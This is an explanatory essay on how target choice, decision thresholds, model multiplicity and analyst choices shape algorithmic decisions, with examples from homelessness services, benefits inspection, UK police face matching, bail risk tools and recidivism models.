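Suppose one applicant has often been in jail and in hospital, and scores 18, 16 and 17. A second lost a flat after a rent increase, sleeps in a car and rarely uses public services, and scores 4, 3 and 5. The first applicant will be ahead in the queue. If the county instead predicted who would still be homeless in a year, a model might put the chance at 40% for the first applicant, who has a relative with a spare room, and 70% for the second, which would reverse the order. Both orders are defensible, because the county could reasonably want to prevent either kind of harm. Researchers elsewhere have built models to predict a return to homelessness,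 chronic homelessness or high use of costly services, and each would produce a somewhat different queue.

The county's targets also depend on who pays, since a hospital stay that Medicaid did not fund doesn't count, however serious the illness. For people with too little history in the county's records, staff use a short survey instead. This makes up for the missing data, but its developers validated the survey against the same three outcomes, so the definition of need is unchanged.

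Cheng and colleagues found that the old interview tended to give White clients higher scores than Black clients. After the change, more clients of both races received services, but the gap between them did not shrink. The researchers attribute this partly to the survey, which staff used about twice as often for White clients, and partly to eligibility rules. The study can't isolate the effect of the target because the county changed its data and its method of assessment at the same time. The scores still matter a good deal here because strict eligibility rules leave staff little room to move anyone up or down the waiting list.

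### Predicting risk or predicting benefit

The housing tool estimates who is likely to end up in jail or hospital, but not how much a home would reduce each person's risk. The health programme had the same limitation, whether its target was cost or illness, because it was based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses two examples to explain the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing how an action would change it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to predict rain, because umbrellas are known to keep people dry and don't affect the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it.

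Let *Y*(0) be 1 if a person would go to hospital without help and 0 otherwise, let *Y*(1) be the same for that person with help, and let *X* be what the organisation knows about them. There are then two rules for whom to help:

- by risk: help if E[*Y*(0) | *X*] is above a cutoff
- by benefit: help if E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*] is above a cutoff

E[… | *X*] means the average among people with the same known characteristics. Suppose a programme has 100 places and two groups of 100 applicants. Help would reduce the chance of a hospital stay from 80% to 75% in the first group and from 50% to 20% in the second. Selecting by risk would give the places to the first group and prevent about 5 hospital stays, while selecting by benefit would give them to the second group and prevent about 30.

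The two rules can also differ in practice. Liu and colleagues discuss an American program that scored unemployed people by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. A 2003 study found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, officials used risk scores to recommend supervision for people awaiting trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for people at higher risk, but that the effect also varied considerably by race. They caution that the analysis is too limited to support a firm policy recommendation.

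Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the gap between good predictions and good decisions as a recurring shortcoming of systems that make decisions by predicting people's futures. But selecting people by how much help would benefit them also has problems. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so estimating benefit requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions. Many people also believe that the worst off should come first, even if help does less for them. And a prediction of risk may be enough if the help works for nearly everyone, as a large cash payment might for people about to lose their homes.

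A good estimate of benefit does not guarantee a better decision. In one large pilot, researchers gave a randomly selected group of caseworkers a tool that suggested the most effective employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

### Do the available data settle the matter?

An organisation can only predict what it has recorded, so it may have little choice of target. Liu and colleagues partly agree. They argue that cost became a common target in healthcare because hospitals and insurers collect data for billing, not because of naivety. The data also limited CarCorp, and Amsterdam's model could learn only from what earlier investigators had found.

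But the available data usually permit more than one target. Obermeyer and colleagues found three possible targets in one hospital's records. CarCorp could have paid dealers for data on their decisions, and its data scientists advised it to collect that data.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they construct the targets their models predict. One went through 20 to 30 rounds of revision with vets to define animal diseases in clinical notes. Another abandoned a model for coeliac disease because only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common this care over targets is. They do show that people working with limited data still make decisions, including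 whether to abandon a model.

The objection is stronger as a point about responsibility. It may be hard to find anyone who intended a target from an old billing system to determine who gets a nurse, as with a cutoff that an office has inherited. Choosing a different target would still have changed the outcome.

### Does accuracy matter more?

A developer might accept all this and still say that predicting well matters most. Accuracy does matter, because a model that does no better than chance selects people more or less at random, and changing its target won't help much.

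Developers normally measure accuracy against the target they have chosen, so a high figure doesn't show that the target was a good one. The health software predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. The researchers reported that their own three models performed similarly, although that is a matter of judgement. The patients selected by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those selected by the chronic-conditions model, and that difference might matter to a hospital mainly concerned with its budget. Even so, the racial make-up of the selected group varied much more between models than any of the accuracy figures did.

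Focusing on accuracy can also change what a model is built to predict. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists often had firm minimum standards for predictive performance but were more flexible about whether the target captured what they cared about. One set out to predict heart problems in people with diabetes, but switched to kidney problems because heart problems were hard to predict and kidney problems were closely related to measurements already in the data. The data scientist accepted this weakness because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and would have worried more about it if the model were for use in a clinic.

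How accurate a model needs to be also depends on the question. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) reviewed 774 AI applications and argue that, before building anything, teams should compare the performance a task requires with the performance they can realistically achieve. A transcript with a few wrong words is good enough for a voicemail, but the same error rate could be unacceptable in a court record.

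## Decision thresholds as policy choices

The benefits office's cutoff is 9, but the manager could choose 8 or 6 instead. The best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the manager can't determine that from data about claims.

### From costs to a cutoff

The office can make two mistakes. A false positive is an inspection of a claim that turns out to be correct, which wastes an inspector's time and worries the claimant. A false negative is an overpayment that goes through without an inspection. Call their costs C(FP) and C(FN), and let *p* be the probability that a claim contains an overpayment. Inspecting is a mistake only if the claim is correct, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(FP). Letting the claim through has an expected cost of *p* × C(FN). Inspecting is at least as good when

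(1 − *p*) × C(FP) ≤ *p* × C(FN)

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

If a missed overpayment is 4 times as bad as a needless inspection, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.10. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a price on either mistake.

The rule needs a probability, but the office's scores only rank claims. The manager must therefore find out how often claims at each score contain an overpayment, which means inspecting a random sample of the low-scoring ones too. Suppose the rates, from score 10 down to score 1, are 45%, 30%, 22%, 16%, 12%, 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0%. A threshold of 0.20 means a cutoff of 8, and 0.10 means a cutoff of 6. The table shows a month of 1,000 claims, assuming that an inspection always finds any overpayment and that staff cancel nothing.

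| Cutoff | Inspections | Overpayments found | Needless inspections | Overpayments missed | Total cost if costs are 1 and 4 | Total cost if costs are 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 | 75 | 125 | 65 | 385 | 710 |
| 8 | 300 | 97 | 203 | 43 | **375** | 590 |
| 7 | 400 | 113 | 287 | 27 | 395 | 530 |
| 6 | 500 | 125 | 375 | 15 | 435 | **510** |
| 5 | 600 | 133 | 467 | 7 | 495 | 530 |

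The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions. If a justified inspection also takes up staff time, the manager should subtract the cost of that time from the cost of a missed overpayment. The formula also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects, although a needless home visit might be a nuisance to one claimant and terrifying to another. A more detailed calculation could allow for that difference, but it couldn't settle a disagreement between claimants, inspectors and taxpayers about the ratio.

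### The ratio behind an existing cutoff

By the same formula, a threshold of *t* is right only if C(FN) / C(FP) equals (1 − *t*) / *t*. A threshold of 0.50 therefore fits an office that considers the two mistakes equally bad, and a threshold of 0.01 fits one that considers a miss 99 times worse than a false alarm.

The benefits office inspects claims with a 30% chance of an overpayment and lets through claims with a 22% chance. This cutoff makes sense if a missed overpayment is between about 2.3 and 3.5 times as bad as a needless inspection. The manager who inherited the cutoff may never have thought about this ratio, and a director who would put it at 9 may be surprised that the office acts as if it were about 3.

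An implied ratio is therefore poor evidence of what anyone believes, but it gives people something definite to argue about, unlike a cutoff of 9 on a ten-point scale.

### Cost, capacity and habit

Many offices start from the number of staff instead. If the rule is to inspect the 200 claims with the highest probability of an overpayment, the cutoff moves with the workload. If the number of claims doubles one month and the mix stays the same, inspectors will see only claims with at least a 45% chance of an overpayment. A claim with a 30% chance, which they would have inspected the month before, will go uninspected. In a quiet month with 400 claims, they will inspect claims with a chance as low as 12%.

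Inspecting the claims most likely to be overpaid first is a sensible way to find overpayments with a fixed staff, but someone also chose the size of that staff. If the director believes that a missed overpayment is 9 times as bad as a needless inspection, another 300 inspections a month would be worth making, before counting the inspectors' wages. A capacity rule can hide the conflict between that belief and the staffing level because it makes the cutoff look like simple arithmetic.

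People keep other thresholds out of habit. Much statistical software labels a case positive at a probability of 0.50 unless the user changes the setting. That threshold makes sense when a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, but few people who screen for cancer or fraud would say they are.

People sometimes set thresholds by weighing the harms of different errors, without writing those harms down. Suffolk Police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and normally require a similarity score of at least 0.55. According to PoliticsHome, the force says it might justify a lower threshold immediately after a terrorist attack. Missing a suspect would then be much worse, so the force would accept more false matches.

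### The face-match threshold that UK police raised and lowered

British police also search for faces after a crime. An officer submits a photo, perhaps from a security camera, and an algorithm compares it with about 19 million photos of people taken in custody. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system, forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. The threshold sets how similar a custody photo must be to appear in the results. An officer can reject a photo that appears, but never sees one that falls below the threshold.

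The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm with photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. In the table, a false match means that a search for someone who was not in the database returned at least one other person.

| Threshold | Searches that returned the right person | False matches, all | Asian | Black | White |
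|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

Lowering the threshold produces more results, with fewer misses and more false matches. It also changes the gap in false match rates between groups, because the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in some groups than in others. No pair of different people reached the threshold at 0.90, but at 0.80 the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women.

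Whether the gap then grows or shrinks depends on how it is measured. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 increases the difference between Black and White people from about 5 percentage points to 39, but reduces the ratio from more than 100 to about 4. Raising the threshold to 0.90 moves the gap to searches for people who are in the database, where the algorithm found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black subjects.

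A similarity score isn't a probability, so the cost formula doesn't apply to it directly, but the same reasoning holds. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 7.1 more of every 100 people who are in the database, and adds 2.7 false matches for every 100 people who are not. If half of all searches are for people in the database, the lower threshold is better unless a false match is more than 2.6 times as bad as a miss. If a tenth are, the lower threshold is better only if a miss is at least 3.4 times as bad as a false match.

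The laboratory's figures support a reasonable case for the lower setting, but the two kinds of error harm different people. A missed match harms victims of crime, while a false match puts people with a photo in the database at risk, and a wrong candidate usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted photo. The laboratory also found that the choice of whose photos to submit can affect the demographic balance of the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

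*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council and reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

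After that fall, three-quarters of the searches that used to produce a lead no longer did. In the laboratory, even the strictest setting lost only about 8% of the true matches. Some of the difference may come from blurred or badly lit photos, which would tend to score lower than the volunteers' portraits. The rest may be false leads that officers were better off without. The published accounts don't report how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, so nobody can tell from them whether the reversal was worth it.

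They don't include the threshold either, which the Home Office and the council refused to disclose. The *Summary* does say that the police setting returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At the same threshold, false matches could be more common in practice than in the test, because the police database is about a hundred times as large and each photo has more chances to resemble a stranger's.

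Few people outside the police and the Home Office could have challenged the decision. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said the Home Office had the first findings in March 2024 and its ministers knew of the bias by that October. The ICO, the data protection regulator, found out in late November 2025 and said it was disappointing that it had not been told earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

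The Home Office's defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review every possible match, and that police must find other evidence before they act. The police inspectorate's November 2026 report on how well these safeguards work found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, so officers had more than 200,000 sets of results to check.

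The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says a replacement algorithm will be available to forces from 2027, and promises an independent watchdog and compulsory testing for bias. The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as "without bias". A year earlier, the *Summary* made the more cautious claim that police could use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. Someone will still have to choose one of those settings and keep to it despite further complaints about missing leads.

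### Bands that change only what the reviewer sees

A face-match threshold removes candidates from the officer's screen. The benefits office's cutoff leaves every claim visible but determines what happens if staff do nothing, much like the cutoff of 18 in Allegheny County's child welfare tool, which a later section covers. A score band constrains staff less than either. The office could drop the default, label each claim "low", "medium" or "high", and leave staff to decide every case.

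The position of the cutoffs would still matter. In 2011 Kentucky scored people awaiting trial from 0 to 24, and the Minneapolis Fed gives the bands as 0–5 for low risk, 6–13 for moderate and 14–24 for high. A judge who saw only the label could not tell a 6 from a 13, but would see a 13 as moderate risk and a 14 as high.

Showing decision-makers less detail can help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. Some saw no AI score, some saw the model's full score, and the rest saw only whether the score was above or below a single threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving a loan that was repaid or denying one that was not. Both kinds of mistake therefore cost them the same amount, so the best threshold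 under the formula is 50%.

The people who saw that line did better than every other group. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the full-score group. The lines at 30% and 70% were just as simple to read, so simplicity alone can't explain the result.

This is probably because people often give a score the wrong weight. Suppose the model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 55%. Approving the loan is the better choice, but a loan officer who distrusts the model might deny it. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the officer can't tell this applicant from one at 95%, and is more likely to approve both. Similarly, showing only that a score is below 50% makes denial more likely.

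The participants in this experiment knew nothing useful that the model didn't. A caseworker who has just heard about a death in a claimant's family does have such information, and may need to know whether the claim was barely over the threshold or far above it. Dreyfuss and Hoong also predict, from past decisions, that personalised thresholds, which would differ from the standard one for about 45% of the specialists, could add another 2.5 points of accuracy. If a bank used personalised thresholds, its designers would choose what each employee sees in order to change what that employee decides, although the employee would still have the final say on every loan.

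### From risk scores to release recommendations

In American courts, thresholds can turn risk scores into explicit advice. The Public Safety Assessment, which many judges see before they decide whether to release a defendant, uses age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. A third score flags the risk of a violent crime. A separate table, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation such as release, monitoring or cash bail.

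*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that local courts, public defenders and prosecutors together choose the recommendation for each combination of scores in that table. The recommendation also depends on the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). A defendant who scores 4 and 3 could therefore be recommended for release with monitoring in one county and cash bail in the next, even with the same algorithm and the same criminal record. A judge in either county would see a recommendation that looks like the risk tool's output, although a local committee chose the recommended action.

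### Do judges take any notice?

The choice of threshold matters little if judges ignore the recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers gave judges the assessment only in cases whose number ended in an even digit. Judges could accept, modify or disregard the recommendation. They often disagreed with it, and when they did, the recommendation tended to be harsher than their decision.

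In Kentucky and Virginia, the tools recommended less incarceration than judges had usually imposed. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. A manager who moved a cutoff in such a system might change the recommendation in hundreds of cases but the outcome in very few.

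But a small overall effect can conceal a large effect near the threshold. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a sharp cutoff (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright (2025) used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the score. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges had previously been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 65 to 70.

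Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the official advice was to release. In terms of the formula, the advice lowers the judge's own cost of a false negative, so the judge needs a higher risk before imposing harsh terms, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant.

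The two findings are compatible. Albright measured bail terms near a cutoff, while the brief looked at how many people ended up in jail. Someone who can easily pay a small bail goes home whether or not bail is required. The Intercept (2020) reports that the rate of release without bail in Kentucky rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made risk assessment mandatory, though that early rise may not have lasted.

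Albright found that judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same risk score. Kentucky set the same threshold for everyone, but Black defendants just below it were less likely to receive the recommended leniency.

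## Equally accurate models that decide individual cases differently

After a team has settled the question and the target, it still has to choose a model, and several may be equally accurate. Suppose the benefits office tests two models on 100 past claims with known outcomes. Each model labels every claim "overpaid" or "correct", and each gets 10 wrong. If both are wrong about the same 10 claims, they agree on all 100, and for these claims it makes no difference which one the office uses. If their errors don't overlap, they disagree about 20 claims, because each model is right about the 10 that the other gets wrong. Switching models would then change the labels on 20 people's claims but leave accuracy at 90%.

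### Counting the people affected

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gave developers a way to measure it. They start from a reference model *h*<sub>0</sub>, normally the most accurate one in some class *H*, such as all linear models. The Rashomon set contains every model in that class whose error rate is at most ε above the reference model's:

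*R*(ε) = {*h* in *H* : error(*h*) ≤ error(*h*<sub>0</sub>) + ε}

If the reference model is wrong about 10% of cases and ε is 1 percentage point, every model in the class that is wrong about 11% or fewer belongs to the set. Predictive multiplicity exists if at least one of them gives somebody a different prediction from the reference model. Marx and colleagues measure how much of it there is in two ways:

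- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer swapped the reference model for a single other model in the set.

Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ widely. If four models are each wrong about a different 25 people out of 100, any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. But for every person, one model disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

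Accuracy limits discrepancy because, when there are only two possible labels, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy therefore can't exceed 2 × error(*h*<sub>0</sub>) + ε. With an error rate of 10% and ε at zero, the limit is 20%, as in the benefits office. If the error rate were a third instead, the limit would be about 67%.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to risk scores by counting people whose estimated risk would change by at least a chosen amount. It also describes ambiguity in practical terms, as the share of cases an office would have to leave to some other method if it refused to use any contested prediction.

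### Two studies of reoffending

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to 5,380 records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected about people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The best linear model had an error rate of 33%. Among models with an error rate up to 1 percentage point higher, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for Black people and 37.2% for White people.

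The researchers got these figures by using optimisation software to search for models that disagreed. When they instead trained 1,100 ordinary variants of one standard method on the COMPAS records, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The higher figures therefore show how much disagreement is possible among the models a developer could have chosen. A developer who was not looking for disagreement would probably find an amount closer to the lower figures.

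A study of a working system found less disagreement between models than the COMPAS figures might suggest. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), by Singh and Castillo, draws on records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Singh and Castillo trained simple scoring systems to predict who would return to prison within five years, collected 78 of similar accuracy, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the decision threshold.

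By the researchers' formula, 78 models that were each wrong about 35% of people could have agreed as little as 54% of the time. The models also weren't near copies of each other, since they gave quite different weights to the same facts about a prisoner. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have narrowed the range of possible models. For example, every model had to lower a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation and keep error rates similar across groups. A developer who requires more of a model than accuracy may therefore have fewer contested cases.

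### Where the different models come from

Besides the inputs and the type of algorithm, developers choose which past cases the model learns from and its hyperparameters, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Independent analysts often make these choices differently, as the next section describes. Many training methods also need a random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. In a neural network, the seed can determine the initial weights and the order in which the network processes the training cases.

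Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested how much the training data affect individual predictions. They created artificial cases, half of which no model could predict better than a coin toss. They then trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases, varying only the hyperparameters and the seed, and the trees made largely the same predictions even on the unpredictable half. Training just 200 trees on random resamples of those cases revealed much more disagreement. A claimant's label may therefore depend on which other people happened to be in the training data.

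The random seed used in training can also affect individual decisions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks in pools of 100 and varied one source of randomness at a time. Changing only the initial weights often left fewer models within the tolerance than changing only the order of the data, but those fewer models often disagreed more. The number of models within the tolerance is therefore a poor guide to the number of people affected. The tasks were standard benchmarks, such as recognising spoken letters and photographs of clothing, so the results don't show how many decisions about benefit claims or prison releases would change with the seed.

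### A reason or a random seed

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, sort developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, though most real choices are a mixture. Developers make intentional choices because they understand the effect; for example, they may use a simpler model so that staff can follow its reasoning. They make conventional choices out of habit or convenience, or because they have no alternative. Nobody can foresee the effect of an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, without training the model and looking at the result.

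Suppose a developer at the benefits office trains a model with seed 1 and deploys it. Seed 2 would have produced an equally accurate model that labelled 20 of the 100 claims differently. The developer had no more control over those 20 outcomes than someone tossing a coin has over how it lands. Choosing the seed counts as influence on the broad definition, because it made a difference, but nobody influenced the outcomes in any useful sense. A later section covers whether people are still responsible for effects they did not foresee.

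Now suppose the developer trains models with 50 seeds and keeps number 37 because it wrongly flags the fewest single parents. The seed is still an arbitrary number, but the developer has picked the model for a reason and has influenced who gets inspected. Amsterdam's team did something similar when it reweighted its training data to make wrongful flags more equal between nationalities. An outsider may not be able to tell from the deployed model alone which of these things happened, and so would need a record of the models the team trained and why it kept the one it did.

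An ambiguity of 44% therefore means that accuracy alone doesn't determine the prediction for 44% of people. Someone choosing between equally accurate models could influence those predictions, but the figure isn't evidence that anyone did so or knew they could. The figure also counts predictions, some of which a reviewer might still reverse.

Low ambiguity isn't evidence that people had little influence, either. The models in a Rashomon set normally share a target, and often a dataset and a threshold. If every good model of medical costs gives a sick patient a low score, the person who chose to predict costs affects that patient's chances more reliably than if the models disagreed. Ambiguity also depends on ε and the class of models, which people also choose.

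### What to do about contested cases

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose giving each person a conflict ratio, which is the share of models in the Rashomon set that support the less popular prediction. If 70 of 100 models would flag a person's claim and 30 would not, that person's conflict ratio is 0.30. The ratio runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.50, when they split evenly. An organisation could send cases with a ratio above some level to a human reviewer instead of relying on the model.

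The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons", and Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios are one way to comply. The Act does not prescribe this method, and the delay to its high-risk duties also covers this requirement. The method need not take much computation. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, close to the 52% from an exhaustive list of more than 2 million. But a conflict ratio of 0 may only mean that the developer didn't train a varied enough set of models.

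Sending contested cases to people also misses errors that the models share. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, tested a system that passes a case to an expert when the models' combined prediction is close, or when small changes to the input would alter it. Using several models instead of one let far fewer wrong predictions through unchecked, but moderately increased the experts' workload. They warn that the models can still all agree on a wrong prediction, and an expert may never see that case.

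Another approach is to make the models agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, repeatedly took the pairs of models that disagreed most and found the cases where one gave clearly higher probabilities than the other. They checked which model had done worse on those cases, then moved its predictions towards the true outcomes and the average of all the models. With 25 models on each of four datasets, this made differences of more than 5 percentage points between pairs 91% to 99.8% less frequent. Accuracy was between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher than with simple averaging of the models. Someone still has to decide how to weight the outcomes against the average, and people may never learn that the models disagreed about their cases.

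Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the benefit of the doubt by using the lowest score from any of the 78 models. Among people released in 2019, this rule wrongly labelled 28% of those who did not return to prison as likely to return, compared with 43% for their ordinary models. It also missed 31% of those who did return, up from 17%. Since 29% of the whole group returned, the rule spares about 11 people in every 100 a wrong label and misses about 4 more who go back to prison. By the reasoning used for thresholds, the rule is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong label.

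### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If several models are equally accurate, an organisation can choose the one that treats groups most equally, and will find it harder to defend a discriminatory one as necessary for accuracy. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise the US legal argument in *Allocation Multiplicity*. An employer or lender can defend a model with discriminatory effects as a business necessity, but may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Some courts have expected the organisation itself to make a reasonable search for one.

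In the Catalan study, a search among models within 1 percentage point of the best reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups to about 5 points for people released in 2019, compared with 15 for RisCanvi. Most of that improvement may have come from better training data, because the new models' gap in missed reoffenders already averaged about 6 points before the search. A model that looks fairer on past cases can also be less fair on new ones.

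A fairness rule may also fail to single out one model. When Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS model with the smallest racial gap in accuracy, they found 102 others that were nearly as accurate and had nearly as small a gap. The developer would still have had to choose among these models, either by another criterion or arbitrarily.

### More qualified people than places

Jain and colleagues argue that when places are scarce, searching for better models can miss much of the freedom in choosing who gets them. Suppose ten people apply for five places, six of them are qualified, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and 4 ways to choose one of the four unqualified people, so 60 different selections would be equally good by the number of qualified people selected. Comparing two models would show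 at most two of these selections. They call the existence of many equally good selections allocation multiplicity.

The researchers tested the idea on a partly synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of racial bias. In one set of simulations, 250 of 1,000 patients got a place on a care programme, and about 320 qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers generated models of nearly equal accuracy in four ways, for instance by resampling the data or using different facts about each patient. Under each model, about 218 places went to qualified patients, so roughly 100 qualified patients missed out. Often the same people missed out each time, and between 10% and 30% of qualified patients, depending on the method, never got a place under any model.

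The models also left a racial gap. Even in the fairest selection each method found, the Black patients selected had 12% to 19% more chronic illnesses than the White patients selected, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be chosen. In another, equally good selection, the Black patients had 14% fewer than the White patients. But the researchers constructed that selection knowing who would become ill, so it does not show what a hospital could have achieved at the time.

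A hospital could hold a partial lottery. Jain and colleagues gave the first three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores, then drew lots for the rest among the next 125, with better odds for higher scores. The share of places that went to qualified patients fell only slightly, from about 87.5% to 86.9%. The benefits were also small in this setting, since the racial gap was 11%, close to the best that the models had achieved. When there were places for half the patients, the lottery did more to stop the same people losing every time. The hospital would still decide how many places to put in the draw and who could enter it.

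## What happens when many analysts study the same data

Managers and politicians also rely on findings about the world, such as whether a policy has had any effect. An analyst makes dozens of choices to produce such a finding, and someone who reads only the conclusion can't see them. Researchers have two ways to measure how much these choices matter.

In a many-analysts study, the organisers give independent teams the same question and the same data, and each team decides the rest. In a multiverse analysis, one analyst lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination and reports how the result varies.

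Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether a reminder letter reduced overpayments. An analyst could count all overpayments or only large ones, keep or drop claims that people later withdrew, and compare this year's claims with last year's or with those in a neighbouring town. A multiverse analysis would run all eight combinations of these choices. If the letter seems to work in the four that use last year's claims but not in the four that use the other town, the office knows that the choice of comparison is the one to debate. However, a multiverse includes only the options its author thought of, and it gives combinations nobody would use the same weight as common ones. If the office instead gave the data to eight teams, it would see the choices people actually make, including their mistakes.

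### Referees, brain scans, immigration and markets

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published an early study of this kind, in which 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts that 20 teams found statistically significant evidence of bias (a result that chance alone would rarely produce) and the other nine did not. No two teams used the same statistical model.

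Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, no two teams prepared the scans the same way, and the differences affected their conclusions.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the teams used the same international survey data, and their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) looked at a random 20 of these teams. Counting each team equally, about 59% of estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 22% were significantly negative and 19%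 significantly positive. Breznau and colleagues had recorded every step of each team's work to try to explain the spread, but the recorded choices explained very little of it.

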